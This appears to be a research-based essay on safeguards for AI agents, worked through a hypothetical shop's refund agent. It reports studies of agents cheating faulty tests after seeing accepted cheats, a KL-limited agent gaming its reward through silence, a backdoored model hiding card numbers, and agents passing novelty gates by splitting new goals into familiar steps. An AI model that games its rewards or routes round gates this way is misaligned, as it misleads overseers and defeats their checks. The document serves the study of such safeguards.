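Past approvals are less reliable as precedents when people gave them carelessly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, and another approved requests without much thought when in a rush. People may understate such habits, so carelessness could be more common than reported.

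Of the 107 respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. Deletion made many of them cautious: 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions. A record of approvals may therefore be more reliable for deletions than for routine requests, even though it contains fewer deletions.

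Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of tiredness or time pressure. They cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. A program that approved everything would agree with those users 93% of the time, so a long run of approvals is weak evidence that anyone considered the action. A record of approvals would also have included the dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers let through.

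An approval can also repeat the agent's own mistake. When the assistant in Wu and colleagues' study wrongly described data as necessary for a task, people shared it 78.2% of the time. If the shop's agent falsely reports that it has verified a customer's bank account, the manager's approval will be based on that false claim, and so will every refund that relies on the approval.

It should also be clear what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The user could not tell whether the agent's new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

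Good approvals can go out of date. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains at that moment, so a user who approved it in March may be permitting something different in June. If the shop's manager approves bank refunds because the card system is down, that approval should end when the system works again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reusing an approval only while its conditions remain valid. Software must therefore save the conditions with the approval. Conleash cannot yet express even a simple time limit such as "allow for today".

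Bad examples do further damage if the agent can read the record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to write code that cheated the test. Working alone, agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, the agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled with whether the automated tests had accepted it. Among these agents, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

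Labelling a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. In another, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. One explanation Vaid offers is that the record shows agents a method that works, whatever its label. The shop should therefore remove bad examples from anything its agent reads, and keep the record of approvals where only the gate can use it.

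The habit also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new session may therefore undo much of the increase in cheating.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results do not show how often this would happen with refunds. But they show that an automated check can create a harmful precedent without any person approving it.

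### Writing the scope in advance

A deployer can write down in advance what the agent may do, rather than collect approvals one by one. Makers of automated vehicles do this with an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. It might specify motorways, daylight, dry weather and a maximum speed. When conditions fall outside it, the vehicle has to hand control to a driver or stop safely, even if it has driven in similar conditions before without trouble.

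The shop could write a similar scope for refunds. It might let the agent pay up to €100 to the original card, or to a bank account in the customer's own name if the card has expired and the shop has verified the account. This covers combinations of amount, product and customer that nobody at the shop has seen, and a manager can read it in a minute, while a thousand saved approvals are much harder to check. But the scope covers expired cards only if its author thought of them, whereas a precedent can come from a request that nobody expected.

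Written scopes can also improve with experience. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computations. After using it, the developers refined the rules on when agents must ask the user for approval. Agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, since that could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

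Rules written in advance do not always protect better than separate decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second had a language model review the actions. A third set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

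The group with written rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than the group that decided on each action individually, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and a smaller share than the language model, by 14.5 points. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", so people still had to make most of the decisions during the day. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through when asked about them.

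Yan cannot isolate the cause because the three designs differed in several ways, but the rules were also very coarse. Three of the four categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it. "Ask" was a sensible choice for those categories, since "never" would have blocked necessary work and "allow" would have permitted excessive actions. A "spending money" rule at the shop would have the same problem, because it would treat the verified customer's refund and the thief's alike. The shop's scope can separate them only if it includes a condition such as account verification and the gate can check that condition without relying on the agent's own report.

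## What has been proved about agents that avoid unprecedented events?

A written scope depends on its author's foresight. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter prove that an agent can, in principle, avoid being the first to cause an event that nobody has thought of. Their agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run on a realistic task. The proof still matters because it shows what such a guarantee requires, and later papers use similar mathematics to study how developers train language models.

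### An agent that plans for the worst

The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It has a large set of world models, each giving the probability of every possible next observation and reward. Each model $\nu$ starts with a weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to 1. As observations arrive, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the models that predicted them best.

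To choose a plan, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total. It then takes the plan that does best in the worst of these models:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of plan $\pi$ in model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

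Suppose the shop had such an agent, and it could either pay the bank refund or ask the customer for another card:

| World model | Weight | Value of the bank refund | Value of asking for another card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank refunds are safe | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Some are fraudulent | 8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A bank refund ends all future reward | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that averaged over the models would value the bank refund at 0.866 and pay it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models and also pays, because the worst value they give the refund is 0.7. With $\beta = 0.99$, it must keep all three, so the worst value is 0 and it asks for another card.

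Such a cautious agent would learn little about bank refunds. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. Before each action, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would collect in that world. It defers to the real mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, it might draw the world in which bank refunds are safe and a mentor who would pay this refund. The mentor's value would be 0.9, and the agent's worst-case value would be 0.6. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. It always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

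Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They do not prove how long either takes. They assume that the agent's models of the world include the true one, that its models of the mentor include the true one, and that its actual rewards never fall below some positive amount.

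### The theorem about precedents

Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let $E$ be an event that has not happened yet, such as one customer's refunds passing €5,000 in total. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own choosing is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The symbol $\mu$ stands for the true world, and $w(\mu)$ is the weight that the agent gave it at the start. The imagined world $\mu_E$ is exactly like the true one until $E$ happens, and gives no reward from then on. The constant $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ is the ratio of the two worlds' starting weights.

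The theorem applies only if some program, running within certain limits on time and memory, can check whether $E$ has happened. The limits ensure that the imagined world is simple enough to be one of the agent's models. Nobody has to write the program or know what $E$ is.

In the proof, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so observations before then leave the ratio of their weights at $c_E$. As long as the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its models, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses an action with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

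The remaining danger is that the agent drops $\mu_E$ from the models it keeps. This cannot happen while the current weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, or equivalently, while the weight of the true world is above $(1-\beta)/c_E$. A run of misleading observations can lower the true world's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. Choosing $c$ so that $1/c$ of the starting weight equals $(1-\beta)/c_E$ gives the bound.

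Suppose that $c_E w(\mu)$ is one in a million and the shop wants 99% assurance. Then $(1-\beta)/10^{-6}$ must be at most 0.01, so $1-\beta$ can be at most one in a hundred million. The agent would have to plan for the worst of the models that together hold 99.999999% of its belief.

A weight of one in a million is also a generous assumption. A common choice is to halve a model's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. One in a million then corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would have a weight of about $10^{-301}$.

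Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, since this should raise the weight of the true world. But this would not raise $c_E$, because the mentor's experience fits the imagined world equally well. Even if $w(\mu)$ came close to 1, the shop would still need $1-\beta$ to be at most a hundredth of $c_E$.

### What the guarantee costs

The first drawback is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that examines every possible history up to a planning horizon. If a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay, and the agent ignores rewards that count for less than 1% of their original value, the horizon is 44 steps. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible results of each, there are $10^{88}$ histories, and the agent has to examine them all for every model it keeps.

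The constant $c_E$ also differs between events. A short program can check whether a customer's refunds have passed €5,000, so the corresponding imagined world has a relatively high weight. Checking whether a message has broken a contract with a supplier would take a much longer program. At the same $\beta$, protection against this event is therefore weaker, although breaking the contract may be far worse for the shop.

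The agent also avoids harmless events that have never happened before. Its protection against $E$ can fail only if the weight of the true world falls too low, so while that weight stays high, the agent avoids every event whose constant is at least as large as $E$'s. These could include the first refund to Norway and the first order for more than 50 items, which the agent would have to avoid or leave to the mentor. Some events, such as the agent's millionth action, happen whatever it does. If the models it keeps include an imagined world in which reward ends at that point, every plan will have a worst-case value of 0 and the agent will have to defer to the mentor. These deferrals eventually stop, because the weights add up to 1 and only a limited number of imagined worlds can have enough weight to affect the agent's decisions.

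The guarantee covers only the action that completes an event. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. For any $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the coin is not fair. This event is unprecedented and a program could check for it, yet it is certain to happen. With a high $\beta$, the mentor will probably complete it with an ordinary flip. At the shop, the agent could pay one customer 50 refunds of €100 and then leave the customer's next refund to the manager. The manager would see a routine request for €100, and approving it would take the total past €5,000.

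A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), replaces the worst case with a large imagined loss. Its agent considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's usual work earns 0.9 per step, and a new scheme seems to earn 1 with a probability of 99.9% and $-L$ otherwise. The scheme's expected reward is $0.999 - 0.001L$, which is less than 0.9 if $L$ is more than 99, so the agent will then refuse it. An agent that has been doing well therefore has a strong reason not to experiment. A safe mentor takes over whenever the reward the agent predicts falls below a fixed threshold.

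Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent's total shortfall against its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has triggered it. This second guarantee may not cover a harmful event, which may be too complicated, and it also applies to harmless events that are simple enough.

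### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models use a different safeguard. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving too far from a base policy, usually the model as it was after learning to predict human text. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

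where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\rho$ is the base policy and $a$ runs over possible courses of action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new policy always does something that the base policy does once in 22,026 cases, the divergence is 10 nats. If the base policy would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so a limit on KL divergence rules it out completely.

This would be excellent protection if the base policy were a trusted person, but in practice the base policy is a learned imitation, which can give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose the shop's staff never pay refunds to unverified accounts, but an imitation of them does so once in 1,000 cases. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation is at zero distance from it but at infinite distance from the staff.

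More training data might seem to solve this by making the imitation more accurate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that it does not help much once something unprecedented has happened. They study an ideal imitator, $\xi$, that combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when an event $E$ happens for the first time. For any target $v$ below the highest expected reward the agent could achieve, there is a policy $\pi$ that exceeds $v$ and whose divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, satisfies

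$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x)).$$

$K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, $U$ is the function that scores the agent's results, and $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for planning. The last term is included because the program in the proof needs that number to determine when to stop searching for a good policy. None of the terms depends directly on how long the agent acts afterwards or on how much data the imitator learned from.

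The proof uses alternatives that agree with the record until $E$, much as the proof about precedents does. Suppose the shop has never paid a refund in Swiss francs. One description of its staff is that they always verify bank accounts. Another is that they verify accounts until the first refund in Swiss francs, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. The second takes a few more bits to write, so it starts with less weight, but both fit the shop's records. When the first refund in Swiss francs arrives, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to the second description. An agent trained to earn reward can then behave as that description predicts. The switch adds at most the number of extra bits to the agent's divergence from the imitator, however long the new behavior continues.

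The pessimistic agent and the imitator both consider ways that things could change after $E$, but with opposite effects. The pessimistic agent avoids $E$ because it imagines that reward ends afterward. The imitator allows for the possibility that people behave differently after $E$, which gives a reward-seeking agent room to behave differently too.

Longer experience makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but only very slowly. Proposition 2 of the paper shows that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come after time $t$ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events such as "step $T$ has arrived". After a billion steps, for example, step $10^{100}$ is still ahead, yet it takes only a few characters to describe. The proof alone has little practical force, because a simple event may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime. The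 everyday version of the argument is more persuasive. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous collections of data.

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on the limit. The code for planning alone might take several hundred bits, so the theorem does not show that a limit of 20 bits over an agent's lifetime would fail. But developers often apply a penalty to each token. An agent allowed 0.1 nats per token would have a total of 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits, over 10,000 tokens. It could imitate people closely until something unprecedented happened and use most of that total afterwards.

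Other measures of distance can be worse, such as total variation distance, which measures how much two policies differ in the probabilities they give to outcomes. With a limit on this distance, the agent would raise an action's probability above the base policy's only if the action earned the highest possible reward. This holds even if the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person, so the limit is a poor safeguard where the highest reward comes from bad behaviour.

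### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. A second program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the score was the agent's reward. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

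With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it could establish this silence only some of the time. In both cases, the agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used little more of it, because the original model assigned a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent.

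The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 20-nat agent | Original model, 88.7% | Original model, 96.0% |
| Original model and 10-nat agent | Original model, 84.7% | Original model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

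A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to adopt a behaviour that the original model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data. If they are right, the agent's behaviour differed more from that of people than from that of the model imitating them. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent, so a low divergence per token is little reassurance. With a budget of 20 nats, silence became more frequent.

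The experiment shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitation has not ruled out. It does not test the part of the theorem about unprecedented events, because nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also say that earning the most reward was not what made silence simple, so they did not confirm their assumption that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple. Mixtral is far weaker than current models, and the results might be different for a model that predicts people better.

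A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in summary. An empty reply is only a small departure at the token level, but "the teacher never answers" is a very odd summary. This proposal again raises the problem of choosing a description level. The commenter also notes that someone would need to test whether odd summaries get low probabilities.

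### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps several probable models of the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability any of these models gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

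For example, suppose one model gives 0.90 to a card refund and 0.10 to a bank refund, and another gives 0.98 and 0.02. The imitator refunds the card with probability 0.90, refunds the bank account with probability 0.02 and asks with probability 0.08. If, for the first refund in Swiss francs, one model gave probability 1 to a card refund and the other gave probability 1 to a bank refund, the lower probability for each refund would be 0 and the imitator would always ask.

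The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, if the true description of the person is among the models it keeps. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Let $w$ be the starting weight of the true description. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator always keeps the true description with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$. They also limit how often it asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, then

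$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The total is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. But with two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$ (99% assurance), the limit is about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$. An imitator that made 5,000 decisions a day could ask about every one for 26 trillion years without exceeding that limit.

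In a small simulation, the imitator asked for help much less often than this limit allows. It learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible descriptions of the agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times. Clients needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. In 20 runs, no client left because of unsuitable recommendations. The simulation guaranteed that the true description was among the possibilities, which no one could guarantee for a real person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider this assumption and the difficulty of choosing $\alpha$ the main weaknesses of their results.

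Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include an important model.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that does work with a group of existing models. It assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. The method picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it, and accepts the output with probability

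$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities that the models give } y}.$$

If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

Suppose the shop uses three models and assumes that two are safe. Two give a bank refund a probability of 0.01, but the third has a hidden flaw and gives it 0.90. Each model gives the remaining probability to a card refund. In one round, the method refunds the bank account with probability 0.01, refunds the card with probability 0.545 and rejects the draw with probability 0.445. With up to four rounds, the probability of a bank refund is still below 0.02, and the method gives no answer about 4% of the time.

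Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. With one round it gave no answer for 37% of prompts, and with four rounds it answered them all. Because there were only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

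The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely happens with long texts. They expect it more often when the possible answers are few or tightly specified, so the method should work better for choosing between two refund destinations than for writing a letter to a customer. The guarantee applies to each output separately, so risk can build up over many calls. It also fails if most of the models have the same flaw, which can happen when developers train them on similar data.

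### Quantilizers

Another way to limit an agent is to make it optimise less. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015).

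Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely ways to handle a complaint, one of which is disastrous but appears to earn the most reward. An agent that maximises reward will choose it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the 100 that appear to earn the most, so it chooses the disastrous one with a probability of 1%, compared with 0.1% under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The KL divergence of this quantilizer from the trusted distribution is about 2.3 nats.

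The limit is weaker over a series of actions. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, a sequence of three steps can become $10^3$ times as likely, and a sequence of ten steps $10^{10}$ times as likely. The shop could have the agent quantilize whole plans instead, but then the shop would need a trusted distribution of plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It warns that making the agent more selective may seem to improve its performance until it suddenly fails. A distribution learned by imitating people also has the weakness that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues identified. After an unprecedented event, it may give a harmful action more probability than people would, and quantilizing can multiply that error by $1/q$.

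A variant in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) does not need a trusted distribution. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If the reward is misleading in only a small fraction of states, the agent will probably do well. But it has to visit every state before it can choose, which an agent that avoids unprecedented events must not do.

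### Which guarantees need the training data

The shop has its own records but not the developer's training data, so it matters which of the two each guarantee relies on:

| Approach | What it relies on | Does it depend on hidden training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | The agent's own history and a trusted mentor | No |
| KL limit around a learned imitation | How well the imitation's training covers the present situation | Yes |
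| Imitator that asks for help | A record of a trusted person's choices | No |
| Consensus sampling | Output probabilities from several models, enough of them safe | Not directly, but shared training data can cause shared flaws |
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of actions | Yes, if that distribution is a trained model |

The shop may be unable to obtain even a guarantee that needs only a record, because a commercial language model does not come with an explicit list of weighted world models. Without that list, the shop cannot tell it to plan for the worst of the world models that cover 99.999999% of its belief. The shop could use a first-seen rule instead, but somebody would have to choose the events to watch for, whereas the pessimistic agent does not need such a list of events.

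## Does gating new actions make agents break new goals into familiar steps?

A novelty gate or a first-seen rule usually checks one call or a short run of calls at a time. An agent could therefore reach a goal that is entirely new to the shop without making any call that looks new. People who worry about this tend to conflate it with two stronger claims. One is that the gate will cause agents to drift towards new plans made of familiar steps. The other, more alarming claim is that agents will use such plans deliberately to get past the gate.

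Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. One example is enough to prove that a new plan can pass the gate. Showing that gating makes agents drift toward breaking new goals into familiar steps requires comparing agents that work under a gate with agents that do not. Showing that an agent does this on purpose requires knowing why it chose its plan.

### New plans made of familiar calls

Suppose the shop asks its agent to move the company wiki, which has 1,200 pages, into a program the staff already use for other documents. For each page, the agent reads the old version, writes the new one and checks the links. It has made each of these three kinds of call thousands of times. The shop has never moved a wiki before, but none of the 3,600 calls is new, so the gate holds nothing. That is the right result here, because the shop wanted the move.

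A series of small changes can also add up to one that the gate would have stopped. Suppose the gate passes any price rise of up to 5%, and the agent raises the price of a €50 lamp by 2% a week to keep up with a competitor. After 40 weeks the lamp costs about €110, since $1.02^{40} \approx 2.2$.

Order can also make a plan new. Suppose the shop's record contains the first two traces below, and the agent then produces the third:

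| Trace | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| On record | Check stock | Change price | Update product page |
| On record | Read supplier notice | Change price | Email subscribers |
| New | Check stock | Change price | Email subscribers |

The agent found too many lamps in the warehouse, cut the price and emailed the subscribers, which is a sensible clearance sale. The record contains "check stock, change price" and "change price, email subscribers", but not all three calls in a row. A gate that compares pairs of calls will pass the new trace, and one that compares runs of three will hold it.

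Security researchers call the run of three a minimal foreign sequence. Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, give an exact definition. A run of consecutive calls is foreign if it occurs in the new trace but not in the record. It is minimal if every shorter run inside it does occur in the record. They then show that a gate with a window of $\omega$ calls finds something new exactly when

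$$\omega \ge \ell_{\min},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest minimal foreign sequence in the trace. (The trace must also be long enough to fill the window.) The reason is simple. If some run of $\omega$ calls is foreign, one can remove calls from its ends until any further removal would leave only runs that are on record. What remains is a minimal foreign sequence of at most $\omega$ calls. So if every minimal foreign sequence is longer than the window, no run in the window can be foreign.

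This result came from a puzzle about stide, a successor to the system-call detector of Forrest and colleagues. Stide stores every run of calls of a fixed length from normal behaviour and counts the runs in a new trace that have no exact match. Its developers needed runs of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data, but nobody knew why. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) repeated the work and traced the number to one process in a sendmail attack that produced no mismatches when runs were shorter than six calls. They proposed that the process's shortest minimal foreign sequence had six calls, and Li and Das credit them with showing that this explained the number.

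An earlier explanation for six was that the next call becomes easy to predict from the preceding calls at about that length. Tan and Maxion tested this on a stream of 100,000 random symbols, where earlier symbols don't predict later ones, and found the same apparent improvement at length six. There are so many possible sequences that most long ones occur only once, so the symbol that follows each one looks certain. The need for a length of six therefore came from one particular attack. Another team, using other attacks, had found that a window of two worked just as well.

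The shop cannot know in advance how long a window it will need, and longer windows cause more false alarms. Praetor, whose automaton compares at most five calls in a row, would not detect a sequence like the one in the sendmail attack. Adding up mismatches over a longer stretch, as stide can do, does not help either, because there are no mismatches to add.

Even a very long window would not help with the lamp, because each weekly rise happens in a separate trace and no window within a trace can contain two of them.

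Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that the danger from capable agents lies in long sequences of actions. He says developers can recognise and exclude most actions that are harmful in themselves, and that a combination of a few harmless actions is not much riskier, but that nobody can be sure of this for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen to serve one goal. A person who approves each step may not recognise a sequence that leads to disaster, and *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives this as a weakness of relying on a mentor to intervene. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that automated monitors are also poor at identifying when a deliberately split task becomes harmful.

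### How a gate could change an agent's plans

New plans can therefore pass a gate. Whether the gate makes them more common depends on what the agent does after a refusal, and on who trains or selects the agent afterwards.

Suppose there are two ways to do a job. The direct plan contains a new call, which the gate always refuses, and the piecemeal plan contains only familiar ones. The agent picks the direct plan with probability 0.8 and the piecemeal plan with probability 0.2. Without a gate, it does 20% of jobs piecemeal. With the gate, if it picks again at random after each refusal, up to three times, it does

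$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

of jobs piecemeal and fails at the rest. The agent has learned nothing and is trying to evade nothing. It has only kept going until a plan passed.

If the agent gave up at the first refusal, it would still do 20% of jobs piecemeal, but those would be the only jobs it finished. A manager who looked only at finished jobs would see the share of piecemeal plans rise from 20% to 100%, even though the agent's proposals had not changed. Any test for drift therefore has to count failed jobs too.

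Training with the gate in place could make the change permanent. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. Let $s$ be 1 if a plan has the trait and 0 if not, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training update multiplies the plan's probability. The share $T$ of plans with the trait then changes by

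$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads under natural selection. It follows from the definitions. The new share is the average of $\omega s$, the old share is the average of $s$, and $\omega$ averages 1 because the probabilities must still add up to 1. (A second term covers traits whose measurement changes as the model changes, and it is zero for a trait that one can read off the output.)

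Now let the trait be that a plan uses only familiar calls. Suppose again that 20% of plans have it, that both kinds of plan succeed 80% of the time, and that each update multiplies a plan's probability by its average reward divided by the overall average. Without a gate, $\omega$ is 1 for both kinds and their shares stay the same. If a gate stops half of the direct plans that would have succeeded, their success rate falls to 40% and the overall average to 48%. For piecemeal plans, $\omega$ is then $0.8/0.48 \approx 1.67$, and their share rises from 20% to 33% in one update. It reaches 50% after two updates and 89% after five. Real training algorithms take smaller and less regular steps, but the share would still rise.

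A deployer who never trains a model can have a similar effect by choosing which agents to keep. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of an agent, in which copies survive or disappear depending on how they act. The copies may be running instances of one model or successive versions of an agent's settings. The shop might try four versions of its agent's instructions and keep the one that sends staff the fewest held calls. That version could be breaking unusual jobs into familiar steps, or it could be avoiding unusual jobs.

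### Evidence from training and from people

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following suggestions had become a habit because it raised the reward, even though the reward did not score it directly. A habit of using familiar calls could spread in the same way if the gate made those calls more likely to earn reward, though arithmetic with a half-billion-parameter model is very different from an agent's planning.

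The equation also implies that a trait cannot spread if no response displays it, however useful it would be. This held in a simpler simulation with 8,192 possible pairs of prompt and response. So if an agent never splits a job into familiar steps, training cannot reinforce splitting.

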